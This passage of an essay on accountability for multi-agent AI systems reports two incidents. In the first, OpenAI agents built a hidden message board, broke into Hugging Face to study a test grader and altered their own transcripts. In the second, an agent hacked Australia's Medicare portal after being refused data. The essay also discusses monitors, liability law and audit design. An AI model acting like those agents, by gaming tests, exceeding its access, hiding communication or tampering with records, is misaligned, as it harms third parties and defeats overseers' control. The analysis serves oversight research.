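Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But they also say a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help. This is evidence both for and against the fifth premise. The AI analysts made it possible to reconstruct a four-day sequence of events from more text than anyone could read, but the result wasn't reliable enough for the investigators to be as confident as they would be about a simpler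 incident that people could examine by hand.

The investigators could draw more reliable conclusions when they could check a small random sample. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six of the fifteen, so the first search had missed half of those it could have found. A larger sample confirmed that the transcripts covered only about 25–30% of the attack.

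OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. Checking 100 messages each time was enough to show that the earlier set lacked most of the evidence and the fuller set contained most of it.

The final set of transcripts held a little over 90% of the activity on the board, because the agents had also communicated in places the main records did not cover and many transcripts lacked small parts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of their own records. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

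Some basic questions about the attack remain unanswered, even though the records are nearly complete. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had also stopped. These stoppages had greatly weakened the attack before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know.

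The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. In July, Fortune (2026) drew a similar conclusion from Hugging Face's report and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think most agents were trying to learn how the grading worked more than to get answers.

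The investigators had an analysis agent classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They had the reasoning of almost every agent, but the best explanation of the agents' motives still depends on an analysis agent they describe as often unreliable.

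### Complexity or ordinary failure

Oversight of the system seems to have failed because of ordinary lapses as well as complexity. Its makers did not know what it was doing at the time, and three specialists with a large computing budget could only partly explain its actions afterwards. But IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

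Much in OpenAI's technical report supports this second view, starting with the poor isolation between agents. Agents that were supposed to be separate shared a service that was not built to keep its users apart, and until July many also shared one set of login details.

ExploitGym's developers had also estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI found these patterns afterwards, but the developers' estimate alone was a reason to expect trouble from very persistent agents that could work for days.

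The agents might have behaved quite differently with safeguards on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, and the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This change did not require anyone to understand the agents better.

The training records also contained warnings. OpenAI's later review of the model's training runs showed that the model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. During one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. The fourth premise holds in that nobody could have found the message board in the model's training text, but people could have anticipated the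 attack from these patterns without tracing any behaviour back to a document. However, OpenAI concedes that it found the patterns in hindsight, and searching millions of records is much easier when you know what you are looking for.

The case provides limited evidence about AI overseers. OpenAI already had a system that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs like these. OpenAI now claims that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and hardly ever about hiding from people. But OpenAI knew what the system had to find, and it has published neither a false-alarm rate nor an outside test of the claim.

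An alert would not have been enough, since staff had received one on June 27 and let the run continue. OpenAI's more important change may be that staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff therefore have to understand the agents well enough to justify letting them continue, whereas before they needed that understanding to justify stopping them.

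The ordinary failures seem to better explain why the attack happened and why nobody stopped it. Complexity better explains why it took weeks to reconstruct, and perhaps why staff who had seen the message board in June did not realise what it could lead to. The two explanations fit together, much as in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, where small, understandable faults combined. A single agent on an impossible task might have found the same weak point in the isolation and got no further. The message board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others within hours, so each ordinary failure did far more harm than it would have if the agents had really been isolated from one another.

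The contract review could run into a small version of the same problem. If the manager asks for a current surcharge that a haulier doesn't publish, she has unknowingly set an impossible task, and a persistent agent may look for the figure somewhere it shouldn't. She could prevent that without reading 1,111 transcripts by telling the agents that "not available" is an acceptable answer, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

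### What the outsiders were allowed to check

The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and the terms of the investigation have drawn criticism. In August, Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well the company's safeguards worked and how well it responded.

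OpenAI also controlled what evidence the investigators could see and publish. They could request data but not collect it themselves, and they could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over a hundred. The investigators took no payment apart from the model credits, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating what to remove.

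The investigators still stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond the removals they note. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, and raised the limits on model use so that the investigators could analyse them in time. When their draft said that they had seen only a minority of the attack, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the rest. Their freedom to publish that limitation gave them much more influence over what they received. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

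The restrictions matter most for the dispute about causes. The outsiders could examine the agents' actions in great detail, but their remit excluded the actions of OpenAI's staff, and the case for ordinary failure depends mainly on those. OpenAI volunteered the embarrassing fact that on-call staff had let the June run continue, but not what those staff knew about the message board, who else they told, or why they thought it was safe to go on.

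## Who answers for actions that nobody could follow

OpenAI's staff wrote none of the assignments that its agents gave one another during the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still had to explain the attack. Answerability, the duty to explain what happened and why, is only part of what people mean by responsibility. Blame is the judgement that somebody acted wrongly and deserves criticism or punishment. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm or put it right.

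Answerability, liability and blame often fall on different people. A minister answers to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met. Parents may pay for a window their child broke without having done anything wrong themselves. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody deserves blame but owes no compensation. So the claim that accountability fails when people cannot follow a system might be true of blame but false of liability.

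### One wrong payment

Suppose the purchasing manager's company is pleased with the contract review and lets the same system pay bills. She asks it to settle the month's undisputed freight invoices, including one for £48,000 from Northgate Haulage. An agent near the top of the tree shortens the name to "Northgate" in its brief. Four handovers below the manager, a sub-agent finds two Northgates in the supplier file and pays the wrong one, Northgate Freight, which the company last used three years ago. Northgate Freight is insolvent, and its bank keeps the money to cover an old loan.

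Everybody had taken some care. The manager, as the user, gave a clear instruction, capped each payment at £50,000 and approved the month's total. Her company, the deployer, had tested the system on 2,000 old invoices with no wrong payees, and let it pay only firms in the supplier file. The developer of the model had published its error rates and advised customers to restrict agents that handle money. The tool provider's software had confirmed that the account number belonged to Northgate Freight.

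The company's liability to the haulier is easy to establish. It owes Northgate Haulage £48,000 for carrying its goods, and sending the money to somebody else doesn't settle the debt, so it has to pay again whether or not anybody could have followed the agents. An engineer with the transcripts and enough time can probably explain the error, although in tests, attempts to trace failures to a single step often go wrong. It is much harder to decide who deserves blame and whether the company can recover its loss from the developer or the tool provider.

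Unless a contract settles it, a claim against them would usually turn on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea in symbols. If a precaution costs $B$, and without it a loss of $L$ occurs with probability $P$, then leaving it out is negligent when

$$B < PL.$$

Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to check a payee, which costs £2.50, and the system pays the wrong firm once in 50,000 payments. For a £48,000 invoice, the expected loss $PL$ is 96 pence, less than the check costs, so the company was not careless in skipping it. Skipping the check on 50,000 such payments would save the company £125,000 in wages and lead to an expected loss of £48,000. Under a negligence rule, whoever suffers that loss bears it.

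But the company didn't know that the error rate was one in 50,000. Its test found no errors in 2,000 payments, which at the usual 95% confidence is compatible with a rate as high as three in 2,000. At that rate $PL$ is £72, and the check is well worth its cost. Whether the company took reasonable care therefore depends on an error rate that its test was far too small to measure.

### The responsibility gap

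Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the payment. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make such cases common.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine keeps to the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
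3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast, has more information than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to bear responsibility for them justly.
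6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. So the gap will keep widening.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system has to make some mistakes to learn, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

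The third step doesn't strictly apply to the payment agents, because their weights stay the same while they work. But a slightly different version does apply, since the last agent acted on a brief that another agent had written, and no manual could have specified the brief's contents.

The first step is persuasive about blame but much less so about explanation and liability. Matthias notes that being responsible can mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others may fairly resent or praise her. A company can investigate and explain an action that it didn't control. He then treats moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that nobody can be liable either. That doesn't follow, because the law has long made some people, such as keepers of dangerous wild animals, pay for harm they took every care to prevent. Matthias even describes how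 losses can be covered without blame. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, he writes, society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. One is the lack of anyone to blame. People may also lose the ability to explain decisions they made with AI, and public officials may be unable to account to citizens for theirs. The fourth gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when engineers and users stop feeling obliged to prevent harm. If the manager believes nobody is at fault for what the agents do, she has less reason to clean up the supplier file.

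### Many hands, and the nearest person

Several parties could have prevented the Northgate payment. The company could have removed old suppliers from the file. The tool provider could have required confirmation before paying a firm that had not been paid for three years. The developer could have trained the model to ask when a name matches two firms, and the manager could have asked to see new or dormant payees. Each had some control, but none had enough to be the obvious culprit. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials.

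Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and error messages that operators had learned to ignore all contributed. She also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects both problems to arise with AI agents, because their designers and operators can point to the agents' autonomy. He cites research suggesting that companies may even create the problem of many hands deliberately by how they divide up the supply chain.

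Thompson wanted to judge each person by what he or she contributed and could have known. He rejected both blaming whoever is in charge for everything and blaming the organisation as a whole. Judging individuals is more feasible here than the size of the system suggests. The sub-agents add many links to the delegation chain but no people, so the Northgate payment has the same few candidates for blame whether it passed through four agents or 400. An investigator can ask what each person or company decided without first explaining every step the agents took.

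Blame may instead fall on the person closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty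 to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have braked, so she is not a pure example of a crumple zone. But Uber had given her the kind of job in which vigilance reliably fades, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment. The purchasing manager had less control than Vasquez. Her company could point out that she approved the payments, but she approved a total, and every payee was in the supplier file. A fair judgement of an overseer has to start from what she could see, understand and predict in time to intervene, because an approval shows only that somebody pressed the button.

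### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time has no control at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this "tracing". A person can be responsible for an action she did not control if it resulted from an earlier choice she did control and she could have foreseen the risk. Similarly, a company can answer for its choice to let agents handle its money when it cannot follow what they do. It only needed to foresee that agents sometimes pay the wrong firm, not that one would confuse two firms named Northgate.

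This reply is an objection to the last step of Matthias's argument, since the company could have kept paying invoices by hand. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main point for anyone who accepts tracing.

Tracing has limits because, as the philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005, people often could not have foreseen what an earlier choice would lead to when they made it. OpenAI could foresee that persistent agents with their safeguards off might attack the wrong target, but hardly that hundreds of them would do so to study a check that OpenAI wasn't running. How far responsibility reaches depends on how broadly one describes the harm. If "something goes wrong" is specific enough, every harm is foreseeable, and anyone who deploys a system deserves blame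 for whatever harm follows.

Tracing also bases blame on the risk taken rather than the result, so two companies that deploy the same payment system with the same precautions deserve the same blame, even if only one loses £48,000.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap in responsibility because it consists of several practices with different conditions. People adapt these practices to new circumstances, so when one doesn't fit a case, others may. This seems right about explaining and paying, but it is less reassuring about blame. If everyone took reasonable care over the Northgate payment, nobody deserves blame for it, as with many accidents that don't involve AI. But people are careful partly to avoid blame, and that motive would weaken if agents took over so much work that serious harm was regularly nobody's fault.

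Managers have a practical version of this dispute. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a 2025 panel of academics and practitioners, run with Boston Consulting Group. Of the panel, 69% agreed that holding agentic AI accountable "requires new management approaches", and 25% disagreed. Jai Ganesh of the electronics company Harman, who agreed, wants companies to define which decisions each agent may make and when it must hand a case to a person. Such rules can stay unspoken with human staff. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG replied that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and checking outcomes.

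The split shows only what one selected panel thought, and the two sides are closer than the percentages make them look, since people on both want humans to stay accountable. They disagree more sharply about how many people should be accountable. Shelley McKinley of GitHub favours sharing responsibility broadly between those who create agents and those who use them. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai wants one named person, and says that a company unable to name one is "outsourcing blame". Sharing responsibility broadly invites the problem of many hands. Naming one person avoids that problem, but if that person has no power to stop the system, the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame as its crumple zone.

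### What the law presumes

Legal rules differ in how much they depend on a person who can follow the system.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it presume that somebody can follow the system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (human oversight) | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (automatic records) | Postponed to the same dates | Partly: somebody must be able to trace events |
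| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | No, but there must be a defect |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No, but defendants can still argue that harm was unforeseeable |
| Negligent selection and supervision (US) | In force | Largely |
| Vicarious liability (US) | In force for human agents | No, but it depends on a right of control |
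| Strict liability for risky activities (US) | In force; courts might extend it to groups of agents | No |

The EU AI Act relies most openly on human overseers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 12 requires the system to create those logs automatically.

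The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying hauliers is not on the list, so these articles would not have covered the Northgate payment even without the delay.

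One could also read Article 14 as a condition instead of an assumption, so that a developer cannot legally sell a high-risk system unless someone can effectively oversee it. Much then depends on what counts as effective. A trained overseer with a stop button might seem sufficient, but most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts let a clearly dangerous command through. Telling them about automation bias would probably not have helped much. A deployer that appoints an overseer under Article 26 without making the system easier to follow might formally comply and end up with a convenient person to blame.

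The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely. People can therefore win without being able to explain how the system works.

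Defects are harder to define for agents than for kettles. A system that picks the right payee 49,999 times out of 50,000 may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, so one bad payment would not prove a defect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. That defence becomes more useful when agents are poorly understood. The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. It could help a family whose photographs an agent deleted, but not the manager's company. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for carelessness with AI, so businesses have to rely on contracts and national law.

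California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, directly addresses Nissenbaum's scapegoat by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant had yet won with this argument, but Air Canada had tried it. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars.

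Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI. A later analysis from the California Legislature (2025) records amendments to clarify this, and the law as passed expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Claimants must still prove their case. A defendant in California therefore cannot argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. When people cannot follow a system, this second defense may protect the defendant almost as well as the first would have.

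### Liability along a chain of agents

The law of agency governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), and it already has rules for delegation. Kolt takes them from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of US law. An agent may usually appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

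These rules apply to people and organisations, and Kolt uses them as a guide without claiming that they bind software. Under them, responsibility for the Northgate payment would pass up to the company through several agents that own nothing and cannot appear in court. Consent is also doubtful when nesting is a default setting. A Claude Code user who has never opened the settings has allowed three levels of sub-agents, perhaps without knowing it.

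Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. The rule applies if the employer had enough control over the relationship, whether or not it knew what the employee was doing. Kolt quotes a warning that if this rule were copied for AI, operators would have less control over more autonomous agents and so be less likely to pay. Companies could then reduce their liability by supervising their agents less.

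Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine how US law might apply to a chain of agents. A company that carelessly chooses the first agent may be liable for negligent selection. When that agent chooses others, the more likely claim is negligent supervision. The supervision required rises with the risk, so an agent that designs a library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

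The difficulty of following agents affects negligent supervision more than any other part of the law. If no reasonable monitoring would have revealed the brief that said only "Northgate", the company was not careless in missing it. The claim then fails unless the court traces the fault back to the company's decision to use such a system and finds that decision careless. Kolt raises a similar doubt about the Restatement's limit to foreseeable harm, because agents' behaviour is so unpredictable.

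According to Gabison and Xian, courts have several ways to assign liability even if nobody followed what the agents did. If a system is too opaque to examine, they may infer carelessness from the harm alone. If they cannot separate the contributions of several parties, they may make each of them liable for the full amount. A victim could then collect £48,000 from whichever company is able to pay and leave the rest to argue over their shares. Courts may also decide that groups of agents cause harm so often that using them is a risky activity subject to strict liability.

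Gabison and Xian prefer that the parties settle their shares by contract. They also warn that placing liability only on the orchestrator gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. Their analysis covers systems of up to tens of agents, because in April 2025 they did not expect systems of a hundred or more to become practical soon. Seventeen months later, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once, so it is even less certain how courts would treat a system of that size. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, lists more radical proposals, including amending agency law to recognise computer programs as agents and designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them.

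In its plainest form, strict liability requires only proof that the system caused the harm. A company that must pay for every wrong payment can compare the £2.50 check with its expected loss, an insurer can set a premium from past claims, and neither has to read a transcript. But both need a fairly stable error rate. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who object that deterring behaviour efficiently requires predicting it. Insurers can price a thousand wrong payments a year much more easily than one attack on another company's servers. A small firm whose agents cause an enormous loss would go bankrupt before it had paid, so strict liability might need compulsory insurance, which many countries require for cars.

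Strict liability also leaves open who should pay. Kolt suggests asking who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. These criteria point first to the company for the Northgate payment, since it could have tidied its supplier file in an afternoon. They point to the developer if the harm came from a fault in the model that no customer could have detected.

### The Medicare portal

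An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The damage was small, and people argued mainly about who should answer for it. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal files and left a small test file behind. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information was believed to be affected.

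Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct who knew what. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
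| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |
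| 23 November | The minister for government services releases almost 100 pages of correspondence |

Albanese had to explain an action that nobody in his government had ordered or noticed. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The Turkish newspaper Dünya, in *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* (2026), adds that officials were considering a police referral.

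Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". This explanation addresses OpenAI's intentions, but not why the agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to get round. A government would want to know that before trusting a promise that it won't happen again.

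The government's early account had problems too. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described contacts with three other public bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from that institute.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia. The first 54 days fit the argument about volume, since the company had to search billions of runs and started its review only after the Hugging Face attack in July. The case reportedly involved a single agent, so an explanation can come very late even without a tree of sub-agents. But the other 29 days had nothing to do with the difficulty of following agents, because OpenAI's security team had already documented the incident. Services Australia then took nine more days to tell the prime minister's office.

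The Australian government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Delays of this second kind are easier to legislate against than the first. EU data protection law, for example, gives organisations 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a personal data breach. A similar deadline for break-ins by agents would have brought OpenAI's email forward by almost four weeks, even if nobody understood the agent any better.

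## Building systems that people can follow

A deadline for reporting break-ins applies only after an agent has broken in. Companies can act earlier by running fewer agents, keeping better records, narrowing what each agent may do and requiring a person to approve some actions. Most of these ideas come from computing, accounting or industrial safety and predate language models, but there is still little evidence that they work for large groups of agents.

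### Smaller trees and fixed channels

Suppose the purchasing manager caps the depth of her contract review at two. The tree then has

$$1 + 10 + 100 = 111$$

agents instead of 1,111, and each of the hundred agents on the lowest level reads ten contracts itself.

A depth cap does little about the first premise, the volume of work. Her reading time would fall from about 5,600 hours to 555 if every transcript stayed at 100,000 tokens, but the transcripts would probably get longer because fewer agents would be reading the same 1,000 contracts. If each contract takes 10,000 tokens, the lowest level produces ten million tokens whether a hundred agents do the work or a thousand.

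It helps more with lost information. Two summaries instead of three now separate the manager from the agent that reads contract 612, so a detail that survives each summary with probability 0.8 reaches her 64% of the time instead of 51%. The same agent probably reads contract 613 too, and might notice that it is treating similar clauses differently. The whole review needs 110 briefs instead of 1,110, so she could read them all in an afternoon instead of a working week.

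The main drawback is that the work would take longer. Toby Ord's estimate of how well agents share out work implies that a tenth as many agents would take three to five times as long, though work on contracts is so easy to divide that it may take closer to ten times as long. Less depth might also reduce accuracy, since extra depth helped with some tasks in the MIT tests of recursive calls.

A spending cap catches problems that a depth cap misses, such as two agents that keep sending each other work. The relay message in Microsoft's test network stopped circulating only because the agents reached their action limits. But an agent that runs out of budget halfway through a job may have to answer early, so the software should mark its report as unfinished.

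Fixed channels address the third premise by keeping the group a tree, so 111 agents have 110 links between them instead of a possible 6,105. A company can also restrict what passes along each link, for example to a form with a clause number, the quoted text and a choice of "yes", "no" or "unsure". Fixed formats like this mostly made Barrak's pipelines more accurate, though the pipelines cost more to run than a single model.

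However, a rule about channels has to cover every place where one agent can write and another can read, not just the official ones. OpenAI meant the agents in its July test to have no channel, but they built a message board in a software store.

### Records that link each action to a request

Suppose a colleague runs a supplier audit on the same day, using the same agents and files. The company's log records the time, account and file name for each of six actions, but not which of the two jobs the action belonged to. If each job accounts for at least one action, there are $2^6 - 2 = 62$ ways to divide the six actions between the jobs.

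*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines the property that this log lacks. A system is delegation-observable if someone can use its logs to reconstruct every action taken under a given delegation, including those of sub-agents, without guessing from timestamps. A delegation here is a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, and it can cover many separate runs.

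They also prove that ordinary logs cannot guarantee this. Let $E$ be the set of recorded actions, $D$ the set of delegations, and

$$R \subseteq D \times E$$

the relation that assigns each action to the delegation behind it. An ordinary log contains $E$ and some information about which action triggered which, but not $R$. Two different versions of $R$ can therefore leave exactly the same log.

Investigators cannot always recover a label that a log omits. The proof is short because this conclusion is close to its assumption. Investigators can often guess the label correctly from the timing, so it matters more how badly the guesses go wrong. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the software company Splunk, tested this in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They compared several ways of grouping actions after the event, such as by time or by trace, an identifier that software passes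 along when one step triggers the next.

Grouping actions by trace typically recovered only 6% of a delegation's actions when the agent read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when it often retried failed steps. In the parallel case, a typical delegation's actions were split across 35 unconnected groups. In the workflow with sub-agents, grouping by trace recovered every action, because the simulation happened to give each delegation there a single connected trace. One of the methods still left a median of 10,856 possible groupings in that workflow, though the paper's text and table differ on which method it was.

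Their own solution is a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It stamps every action with an identifier for the delegation and, when an agent delegates further, records which delegation the new one came from. The gateway scored perfectly in the test because it is designed to record the answer in advance, and that score holds only for actions that pass through it. They also built the simulation to strain the other methods, so the result shows that guessing can fail badly, but not how often it does in a normal company.

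The gateway adds very little data or delay. In a small trial with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. If the 1,111 agents took 50 actions each, the extra data would come to about 14 megabytes.

An identifier alone does not show who did what. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, lists what each entry should contain. The entry for the £48,000 payment to the wrong Northgate would look roughly like this.

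| Field | Entry for the Northgate payment |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and every agent since | Purchasing manager, orchestrator, freight agent, invoice agent, payment agent |
| Which agent chose the action | Payment agent |
| Which agent carried it out | Payment agent |
| With which tool | Bank transfer |
| Under whose authority | The manager's, limited to firms in the supplier file and £50,000 per payment |
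| Which rules the software checked | Payee in supplier file: passed. Amount under the cap: passed |

An investigator could use this entry to find the people and agents involved within minutes. But both checks passed, and no field shows that "Northgate Haulage" had become "Northgate" in a brief further up. To make that change traceable, the company would need to store the briefs too. The entry for contract 612 would show only that an agent opened the file, not that it dismissed the fuel clause.

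Complete records may also be unreadable. Besanson uses the term "attribution dilution" for one form of this, in which a record that has passed through many handovers can be "technically complete but governance-illegible". To prevent it, he wants the software to store the record as a tree, with each agent's entries under those of the agent that started it, and never to replace them with a summary. This helps someone trace a suspicious payment upwards, but they must first find out which payment is suspicious. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had nearly complete records and still could not determine the agents' main goal.

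Good records do let the manager ask narrower questions. She could list every login an agent made on her behalf, including the one to the haulier's portal. Mishra and Sharad also suggest an automatic check that raises an alert when a delegation touches a new kind of resource without a new approval. In their example, an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales goes on to read a table of staff pay and posts details in a large chat channel. The same check might catch an agent's first use of a password, but it would also flag many harmless changes, and somebody has to look at the alerts.

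### Permissions that can only narrow

Records help after the event, while permissions limit what can happen in the first place. Besanson requires that an agent's authority never exceed that of anyone above it in the chain. Let $a(p_i)$ be the set of actions that the person or agent $p_i$ may take. The agent at the end of the chain $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k$ may then take only the actions in

$$A_k = a(p_0) \cap a(p_1) \cap \dots \cap a(p_k).$$

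Adding another agent can remove actions from this set but never add any. If the freight agent may only read contracts, no agent below it can pay a bill, whatever is in its brief. The manager can therefore limit what the group can do without predicting its behaviour, which is one way to reduce the variety she has to control.

Narrower permissions could have prevented the Northgate payment. The orchestrator was allowed to pay any firm in the supplier file and passed that permission down in full. If the software had issued a separate permission for each invoice, the one for this invoice would have contained Northgate Haulage's account number, and the payment agent could not have paid Northgate Freight, even though the brief contained only half the name.

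Agents at the bottom of the tree cannot check some rules. An agent that sees one invoice cannot tell whether the month's payments to a haulier have passed a limit. Besanson proposes checking each rule at the lowest level that has the necessary information, so here the freight agent's software would have to approve the payment. Otherwise a rule could get lost as it is passed down, and an agent could get round a ban by asking another agent that had never received the ban.

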